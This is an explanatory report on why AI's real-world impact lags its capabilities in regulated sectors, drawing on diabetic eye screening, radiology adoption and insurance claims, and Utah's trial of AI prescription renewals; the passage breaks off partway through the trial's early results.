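# Deployment lag in regulated sectors and forecasts of AI's impact

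## Capability dates, impact dates and the lag between them

Deployment lag is the time between when an AI system can do a task and when its use has a measurable effect on the people and businesses that depend on that task. The lag can be short in an office that writes advertising copy, because anyone there is free to use a chatbot. It tends to be longer in medicine, law, finance, transport and energy, where a product or a person needs permission before doing certain work. Forecasts of AI often give one date for both capability and impact, and people who plan around that date can prepare for the wrong event.

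### One question, several answers

Each date in this hypothetical timeline is a sensible answer to the question of when AI will mark school-leaving essays. In year 0 a research team gives a model ten thousand old scripts, and the model's marks agree with senior examiners' marks about as often as the examiners agree with each other. In year 1 a company sells software that reads scanned scripts and returns marks with comments. In year 3 the exam regulator, which previously required a qualified person to mark every script, permits machine marking as long as a person checks a sample. In year 4 two of the six exam boards use the software for one subject. By year 9 the boards use it for most scripts and hire half as many examiners, and pupils get their results in a week instead of two months.

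Year 0 is roughly a capability date, when an AI system can do a stated task in testing as well, as cheaply and as reliably as the people who do it now. Year 9 is an impact date, when real use has changed a sector's output, jobs or outcomes by a stated amount, here by halving the number of examiners. The deployment lag is the time between the two for the same task. Exam marking in this story is a regulated sector, meaning the law requires approval, a licence or supervision before a product or person may do certain work. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users, takes place between year 4 and year 9. It is usually slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

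Both dates depend on the thresholds used to define them. In exam marking, the impact date may come years sooner if "impact" means a tenth fewer examiners instead of half. If the model matches examiners on average but goes badly wrong on one script in five hundred, a strict judge will consider it less reliable than they are and put the capability date later. Either choice shortens the lag, even though deployment is no faster. Different thresholds alone can lead two people to measure very different lags for the same technology, so a stated lag means little without the two thresholds behind it.

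Forecasts of transformative AI have the same problem. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it in two ways. The first definition is based on effects and covers AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is a more detailed list, which includes AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. The date when AI meets that item is a capability date, because AI could meet it before any employer had changed anything. Karnofsky saw that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one too. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, adds a reading in between,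 in which the impact is more or less "locked in" by a certain year but has not yet happened. It is clearer to use the term only for the effects.

### Two ways of dividing the road

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, divides the path from capability to impact into three stages. Capability existence comes when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows contain the ability but broad effects have not yet appeared. Societal transformation onset comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. AI researchers mostly forecast when the capability will arrive and economists mostly forecast when the transformation will begin, so a researcher with an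 early date and an economist with a late one may both be right.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process differently. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the diffusion needed for transformative effects to take decades. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives an example from law: building the next language model is invention, putting it inside a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. In slides with the same title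 as the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and pairs each step with the kind of evidence that tracks it.

| Exam example | RAND's stage | Narayanan and Kapoor's stage | Evidence that tracks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with examiners in a test | Capability existence | Invention | Benchmarks |
| Company sells marking software | Between capability and deployment | Innovation | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps people at work |
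| Regulator permits machine marking | No stage of its own | No stage of its own | Legal texts and licences |
| Some boards use it | Operational deployment | Diffusion: early adoption | Surveys |
| Jobs and waiting times change | Societal transformation onset, if many sectors change | Diffusion: adaptation | Economic indicators |

The stages and dates don't match exactly. RAND's last stage concerns society at large, while an impact date can belong to a single sector. Invention concerns methods, while a capability date belongs to a task. A model may also become good enough at a task only after a company has built software around it, so some innovation can come before the capability date. The empty row, for the date a use becomes legal, matters most for regulated sectors. Both schemes allow for delays caused by law, but neither marks that date, which is often the easiest to look up.

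Whether the capability date or the impact date matters more depends on the concern. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should follow capabilities, since a dangerous capability can do harm before anybody deploys it widely, while labour and education policy can follow the economic signs. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point about misuse in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that attackers do not have to go through the slow organisational adoption that delays legitimate use.

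### Why a test score is a weak sign of readiness

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam emphasises subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, over practical skills that are hard to put into a standardised test. They claim more generally that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession.

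The problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks this into parts, two of which matter here. Content validity means that the test covers the whole skill, not only the part that is easy to score. Predictive validity means that the score forecasts performance in real deployment. A benchmark can lack either one even when it is scored honestly. It can also fail because its questions leaked into the training data, so that a model recalls answers it could not have worked out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers neither track nor disclose such leaks.

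Average accuracy can also hide whether a system's errors are predictable. Suppose two systems each mark 90 per cent of essays correctly. The first always marks nine types of essay correctly and always gets the tenth type wrong. The second has a 90 per cent chance of marking any given essay correctly. An exam board could use the first system immediately by sending the tenth type to a person, but with the second it would not know which marks to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* for each task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second scores 0.8², or 0.64, although their accuracy is the same.

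Rabanser and colleagues borrow four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failure can kill people. These are consistency, robustness (does the system hold up when conditions change?), predictability (does its confidence match its success rate?) and safety (how bad are the failures?). They leave safety out of their overall score because a system that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would look fine on average. American aviation regulators, by contrast, work to a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap today is uncertain, but accuracy and reliability are still separate quantities and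 a benchmark usually reports only one of them.

Some researchers would make predictability, rather than reliability, the main target. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) illustrates the argument with a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen at three and plan around it. An AI tool with known limits is usable in the same way, even if those limits are low. The argument seems right for planning in general, and especially for regulated work, because a licence specifies where a product may operate.

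<!-- Correction to the last sentence above. It should read: "That suits regulated work especially well, since a licence is a statement about where a product may operate." -->

### The parts of the lag

Seven things stand between a good test result and a changed sector. A product usually meets them in about this order:

1. Evidence. Somebody has to show that the tool works on real cases, in the hands of the people who will use it.
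2. Approval. A regulator, court or professional body decides whether the law allows the use. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.
3. Payment. A customer, employer, insurer or public budget has to agree to pay, and may need a price or a billing rule first.
4. Liability. The parties settle who bears the loss when the tool makes a mistake.
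5. Integration into work. The organisation changes its routines, records and software so that the tool's output reaches the right person in time to matter.
6. Training. Staff learn to use the tool and to notice when it is wrong.
7. Replacement of old equipment. Machines, buildings and computer systems that cannot work with the tool wear out or go to scrap.

Several of the seven delays can overlap, so the total lag can be shorter than their sum. For example, a firm can train staff while a regulator is still reading the trial results. Some delays also depend on each other in a circle, because approval requires evidence, and good evidence comes from real use, which requires approval. Trials and limited licences are the usual solution.

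Integration is easy to underrate because it involves no official decision. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that among British firms, good management practices are more strongly associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to use AI. Larger firms are too, with about 44 per cent of those with 250 or more staff having adopted it by 2025, against 24 per cent of those with fewer than ten. These are associations, and well-run firms may be quicker at everything, but falling prices alone would not produce this pattern.

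The longest-standing explanation for the lag is old equipment. Factory owners who bought electric motors saw little benefit for decades, until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve industrial innovations, all but one of which required heavy new machinery. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reports that half the firms in an industry had adopted these innovations after 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8. Mansfield found that durable old equipment appeared to slow adoption, but the effect was not statistically significant. Profitability and the size of the investment explained far more. Sarma and colleagues warn against expecting similar lags for AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once and capable systems might help with their own deployment.

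### The S-shaped curve

Once a technology is on sale and legal, its spread often follows an S. A few users try it, others copy them, growth peaks around the middle, and then it slows as fewer people remain to convert. The usual formula is the logistic curve, here in the notation of *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how firms take up AI:

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

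*P*(*t*) is the share of possible use that has switched by time *t*. *L* is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. *k* is the speed of growth, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling. If marking software has a ceiling of 80 per cent of scripts, a speed of 1 and a midpoint in year 6, it marks about 10 per cent of scripts in year 4, 40 per cent in year 6 and 70 per cent in year 8.

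The classic case is American maize. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of land under hybrid seed in each district, and explained the differences in their starting dates, speeds and ceilings mainly by profit. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, counted a district as started when hybrids covered 10 per cent of its maize land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so slow farmers do not fully explain the late start there. An AI tool that needs new evidence or a new licence in each country will start late in some of them for a similar reason.

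Ceilings also differed. Hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent of the land in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were often unprofitable. In a regulated sector, the law can set the ceiling. If a statute reserves final-year scripts for human examiners, better software will not raise *L*.

Forecasters can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the early part of the curve. Compare the marking software above with a rival whose ceiling is 20 per cent and whose midpoint falls in year 4.6. In year 2 both mark about 1.4 per cent of scripts and are growing at nearly the same rate, yet the first will eventually reach four times the use of its rival. Griliches could fit his curves well because most of the adoption had already happened. There is also a selection problem, because people draw these curves for technologies that spread. Dearing notes in *Diffusion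 of innovations* that innovations more commonly fail to take off at all.

An adoption curve looks different depending on whether it counts the people who have tried a technology or how much they use it. Almost no farmer in Griliches's data planted all his maize with hybrid seed the first time, so the share of farmers who had tried it was well above the share of land planted with it. AI use shows the same gap. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours because most people used it rarely.

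## AI that reads medical images: from approval to routine use

Medicine is a good sector for measuring deployment lag because both approval and use are recorded. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, and insurers keep the bills when doctors use them. Eye screening for people with diabetes gives the clearest timeline, since one product does the whole task. Radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays and other scans, has far more products and a famous forecast that can be compared with what happened.

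### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It affects about 30 per cent of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults, according to a 2026 review in the trade magazine Retinal Physician. Regular checks catch it early, but fewer than two thirds of American adults with diabetes keep up with them. The usual screening test is a photograph of the retina, which is used to decide whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

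In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a deep-learning system that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. Given one photograph of an eye that needed referral and one of an eye that didn't, the system would rank the diseased eye higher about 99 times in 100. Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* that it caught 90.3 per cent of diseased cases (its sensitivity) and cleared 98.1 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity), doing as well as expert ophthalmologists or better.

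The company now called Digital Diagnostics combined software with a robotic camera, so that staff in an ordinary clinic can photograph a patient's eyes and get a diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy that no doctor reviews. In the trial that led to the product, which included 900 primary care patients, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. If 100 patients in every 1,000 have the disease, a system with those figures finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers 84 people without the disease, so about half of its referrals are unnecessary. That is probably acceptable where many patients would otherwise get no eye exam.

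| Date | Step | Part of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gulshan and colleagues publish their result on stored photographs | Starting point |
| 2017 | The 900-patient trial ends | Evidence |
| April 2018 | FDA authorises the device, the first autonomous AI diagnostic in any field of medicine | Approval |
| May 2019 | A panel of the American Medical Association creates billing code 92229 | Payment |
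| 2020 | The American Diabetes Association's standards of care accept AI eye exams | Professional acceptance |
| January 2021 | The billing code takes effect | Payment |
| January 2022 | Medicare's national rate takes effect, at $45 to $64 an exam | Payment |

Approval came about a year and a half after the 2016 result. A national payment rate took nearly four years more. Most of these dates come from Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Abràmoff is one of the device's creators, which the paper discloses, and it explains how the company chose its price. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid a median of $175 for an eye exam in 2015, and about 30 per cent of its diabetic patients had one. The company asked what price per patient would let Medicare examine everybody for the same total:

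$$v_e = v_c \times c = \$175 \times 0.3 \approx \$52.50$$

Here *v*ₑ is the new price, *v*꜀ the current price and *c* the share of patients who now get the exam. The company settled on $55. The formula is appealing from the public's side, but a clinic earns less than a third of the old fee per patient examined.

Liability was less of an obstacle than usual. The American Medical Association's policy is that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its performance, and the company agreed to cover clinics for harm from its software's mistakes if the clinics followed the FDA label. So by January 2022 the product had cleared the first four of the seven hurdles that usually separate a test result from a changed sector.

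### What "under 5 per cent" refers to

*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this kind of AI was used after approval. Its database covered more than 107 million patients at 62 American healthcare organisations, including 4,959,890 with diabetes between 2019 and 2023. The widely repeated figure of "under 5 per cent" comes from this paper, but summaries disagree about what it counts.

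Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports on 4.96 million patients with diabetes. Of these, 209,673, or 4.2 per cent, had at least one of five billing codes for eye imaging, only one of which is for AI. The AI code accounted for 3,440 patients, which Shah and colleagues report as 0.09 per cent of patients with diabetes. (Dividing 3,440 by all 4.96 million gives 0.07 per cent, so they probably left out patients last seen before the code took effect.) Jukić and colleagues write that fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. That is literally true, but the 4.2 per cent for all five codes is nearly fifty times the share for the AI code.

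Eye doctors often examine diabetic patients without billing for a separate image, so the share of patients who had their eyes checked is far higher than 4.2 per cent.

The rate of AI exams barely changed between 2021 and 2023, going from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 diabetic patients. Over the same two years, remote imaging read by people grew by 185.4 per cent. In remote imaging, a clinic takes the photograph and sends it to a human grader elsewhere. This also requires a camera and trained staff, so those needs can't be the whole reason that AI stalled. Hutton lists cost, low awareness, poor fit with existing work and the fact that FDA approval covers the software only with certain cameras.

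The database isn't a national sample, and more than 80 per cent of the patients who had AI exams lived in the South, so a few enthusiastic health systems may account for much of the total. The exams seemed useful where clinics offered them, as 7.74 per cent of AI exams led to a detailed follow-up scan, compared with 5.53 per cent of remote imaging exams read by people. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, all the young people with diabetes who were offered an AI exam on the spot completed it, while 22 per cent of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way completed an exam.

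England has a single national screening programme but has also been slow to adopt AI, so America's fragmented insurance system probably doesn't fully explain the delay there. The English programme screens about 2.2 million people a year, and up to three trained graders look at each patient's photographs. In 2016 Tufail and colleagues evaluated 20,258 screening episodes and concluded that software could replace the first grader and save money. Ten years later, according to Retinal Physician, national programmes still hadn't widely adopted it. Scotland is an exception, as it introduced automated triage in 2011, before the deep-learning result. Singapore also uses AI nationally, with people checking part of its work.

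Products also vary widely. Rudnicka and colleagues (2025) ran eight systems on 201,438 routine English screening visits. All eight caught at least 95.8 per cent of the most dangerous cases, about as many as human first graders did, but the share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3 to 61.4 per cent. The best system would reduce human graders' workload by about 1.7 million visits a year, and the worst by only 572,000. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) also found wide variation among seven systems they tested on American veterans, with sensitivities from 51 to 86 per cent. So 2016 is the capability date for the best systems under good conditions, and a hospital still has to find out whether its supplier's product is one of them.

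### Counting medical AI through insurance claims

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, asked how much doctors used medical AI of every kind. They collected the 32 billing codes, covering 16 procedures, that apply only to AI products, and searched for them in a database of claims from January 2015 to June 2023. The database held 16 billion claims according to the preprint and 11 billion according to the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2024.

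The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, yet only four of the 16 procedures had more than 1,000 claims. The most claims, 67,306, were for a heart product that builds a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries from a CT scan and estimates how well blood flows through them. Eye screening came second with 15,097. Two procedures had one claim each and two had none. Most of the codes were new, with a median age of about a year, which partly explains the low totals.

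Wu and colleagues describe the growth in AI eye screening as exponential, while Shah and colleagues found no growth. They used different populations and measures, so both may be right. In either case, use is very low. Wu and colleagues estimate that their database holds about 40 per cent of US claims, which would put the national total near 38,000 AI eye exams in two and a half years. The total could be higher, because the database mostly covers people under 65 and diabetes is more common among older people.

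Price may explain part of the gap in use between the top two products. Medicare set a rate of about $930 for the heart analysis in a doctor's office and about $45 for the eye exam, and the heart analysis was used more than four times as much. This is weak evidence, because the billing codes for the heart analysis had also been in force three years longer.

Joshua Liao and colleagues have since studied both Medicare and private insurance. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes their Medicare study, which covers AI services that radiologists billed between 2018 and 2023. Claims rose from 1,507 in 2018 to 53,586 in 2023, and totalled 83,392 over the whole period. Medicare paid 47.4 per cent of them, worth $8 million, and refused others worth $16.4 million. The "one-third" in Morton's headline is the share paid in 2023, 31.8 per cent. The heart analysis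 made up 90.7 per cent of the paid claims. The data don't give the reasons for refusal, but a two in three chance of not being paid is enough to put a radiologist off, whatever the reason.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the private insurance claims of 15,994,063 adults. AI services rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Over those six years, 8,272 patients, about one in 1,900 of the adults, received at least one, and three quarters of the 14,133 services were again the heart analysis. Use was much more common in flexible plans than in tightly managed ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that stricter gatekeeping in the managed plans may be the reason.

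Billing data miss a lot of AI use, more for some products than for others. A hospital can pay for a triage tool by subscription and never bill a patient for it. Scanner makers build AI into their machines, and other tools, including many AI scribes that draft doctors' notes, run inside a hospital's own record system. Wu and colleagues also left out codes that cover both AI and older software, including the codes for mammography. These studies therefore measure AI use well in eye screening, where the AI exam itself is billed, but poorly in radiology. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used some AI. That is consistent with the billing figure of one patient in 1,900 only if most of that use never appears on a bill.

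### Hinton's forecast and what followed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton later said he had meant only image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

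The forecast predicted when AI would reach a certain capability and gave career advice that assumed the impact would follow at once. The capability prediction has partly held up. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In June 2025 Arvind Narayanan wrote, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog, that as far as he could tell nobody had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI. The career advice turned out badly, because a student who took it would have missed a profession whose average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year.

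Counts of American radiologists vary by method, but all show growth. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports an increase of 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023. A study covered in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* found an increase of about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, which is only slightly more than population growth. These counts are a weak measure of demand because the number of training places limits the number of radiologists. Pay and vacancies are better measures. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

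Workload has grown as well. Rula (2024) reports that imaging per Medicare patient rose by 13 per cent between 2005 and 2021, while Medicare's payments to radiologists per patient fell by 29.1 per cent after inflation. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. The technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage at about 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Software that reads scans faster doesn't help a hospital that can't staff its scanners.

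A shortage of AI products has not held back routine use. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorisations up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5 per cent of authorisations from 2023 to 2025. The number of distinct products is lower than the number of authorisations, because an updated version of an old product can count as a new authorisation.

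About 96 per cent of the authorisations came through a route called 510(k), in which a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that patients do better. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched trial registries and journals for evidence on 1,357 devices and found registered prospective trials for 34, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Only three devices had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had any registered trial. Companies may hold private data that the search couldn't find, but hospitals deciding what to buy can't see those data either.

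### Why the scans still go to a radiologist

Some of the reasons for slow adoption are limits in what the models can do. Works in Progress notes that a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent were tested on data from a single hospital. Training sets usually leave out blurred and ambiguous images, which doctors also find hard. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

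Most of the products are also narrow. A typical one looks for a single finding in a single kind of scan, and about 60 per cent of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. A radiologist with thirty such tools has thirty sets of alerts to check. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to work out which detections are real. If reading a scan means writing a full report on everything in it, these tools had not reached the capability date for that task, however well each did on its own finding. Models that cover many findings at once may change this.

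The remaining obstacles, including payment rules, would exist even for a perfect model. Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. This is a human sign-off rule, which requires a licensed person to approve a decision even if a machine prepared it, and it removes most of the saving from automation. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a rare attempt to relax such a rule for one narrow task.

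The FDA has one approval route for software that assists a physician and a much harder one for software that works alone. Makers of standalone software must show that it will reject scans it cannot read reliably. The eye-screening device took the harder route, and it excludes patients whose photographs are too poor or who have already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Companies have also needed new approval when they retrain a model, so hospitals tend to run older versions. A framework introduced in 2024 was meant to ease this requirement, but Lee and Youn note that nobody has yet measured whether it did.

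Liability is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Some policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The eye-screening company avoided this problem by accepting the risk itself, which is easier for a maker that sells one test than for a hospital that wants software to read everything.

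Rising demand can also keep radiologists busy, even where the software works and doctors use it. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists became much faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, their productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Economists call demand elastic when use grows a lot as something gets cheaper or quicker.

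Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time on it. A reader commenting on the *Works in Progress* article objected that the rest of their time included teaching, hands-on procedures and meals, so the figure is probably too low for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

Most of these obstacles fell away for mammography software. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra to use it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But when researchers compared clinics across 430,000 screenings, those that had adopted the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read films with the software's prompts caught about half of the cancers,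 while others who read the same films without it caught 68 per cent. Many of those using the software seem to have assumed that a film without prompts was clean. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The software was far cruder than today's, but the case is a warning against treating the date of wide use as the date of impact.

### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Radiology has become a favourite example for people who think fears about AI and jobs are overblown. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that technology executives brought it up several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and a White House paper on AI and the economy also mentioned it. Works in Progress argues more carefully that many skilled jobs share radiology's varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand, so better software should at first mean more human work in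 them. Content moderation has none of these features, and machines make 94 per cent of the moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, thinks the example proves very little, because radiologists have legal protections that most workers lack. Patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist, providers can't bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance doesn't cover one. Of the ten AI radiology products he checked, patients could legally use none, and only one had a billing code, which providers could use only alongside human labour. Ten is a small sample, but the rules on payment and sign-off support the same conclusion. West also thinks Hinton's remark was offhand, so its failure shouldn't count against forecasts based on real evidence.

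A commenter, titotal, raised two objections. Hospitals, not patients, would replace radiologists, so it matters little what patients can buy. And the law may forbid these products partly because they don't work well enough, in which case the ban is evidence about AI's limits. West replied to the first that what matters is whether the user has a licence, and the products' authorisations restrict them to trained specialists. On the second, he accepted that the products probably aren't more clearly safe than spectacles, which Americans also can't buy without a professional's examination. But he argued that this is a very high bar, and that many of the reasons for it have little to do with safety. Another commenter, Nick Laing, expected other professions to build similar protections once their own incomes were at stake, which would make radiology a better guide than West allows.

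West is right that a radiologist's pay is a poor guide to a copywriter's, since copywriting needs no licence. It is a better guide to the pay of lawyers or bank supervisors, who also need licences. But legal protection can't be the whole explanation even in medicine. The eye-screening device had permission to work without a doctor, a billing code, a national price and a maker who accepted the liability. Yet its use didn't grow between 2021 and 2023 in the 62 organisations that Shah and colleagues studied.

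## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

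Utah had spent most of the year testing whether a chatbot could safely renew prescriptions for drugs such as blood pressure pills. Renewing a pill that a doctor has already prescribed is much easier than solving a *New England Journal* case, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain most of the delay. Still, a good score on simulated patients doesn't show that a system is safe with real ones. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah suspended its own rule for one company and one task, a rare example of a regulator trying to shorten the lag.

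### A waiver with conditions

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign agreements that temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test a product under supervision, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, says the sandbox is meant for products that lack a good regulatory pathway under current law.

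The trial involves Doctronic, a New York startup founded in 2023 whose chatbot answers health questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but has signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. The trial started that December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and became public in January 2026.

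Under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or against the doctor whose name appears on the renewals. The promise lasts twelve months, can be extended once by up to twelve more, and holds only while the company follows the safety plan in its proposal. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic must report monthly how many requests its AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

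A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI.

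The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew only drugs on a list of about 190, which leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says the list excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. This is doubtful, because the office's memo of 6 May proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

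### Three phases without a pass mark

The plan reduces doctors' involvement in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with doctors, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
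| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time taken |

The agreement sets no score that the AI must reach on any of these measures. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter of 21 April, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), said that phase two would begin only after "consistent safety" in phase one, but didn't define this in numbers. Officials can therefore move to phase two faster or keep the trial in phase one indefinitely without breaking a rule.

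Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. Phase two renewals are the first to go out without a doctor's approval, and with a 10 per cent check, nine in ten of them would get no review.

### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations to renew and 69 per cent of the decisions to escalate, and thought the remaining escalations were too cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

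- 66 that the AI would renew, and the doctor agreed.
- 6 that the AI would renew, but the doctor wanted more information first, such as a lab result.
- 19 that the AI passed on, and the doctor agreed that it should.
- 9 that the AI passed on without needing to, in the doctor's view.

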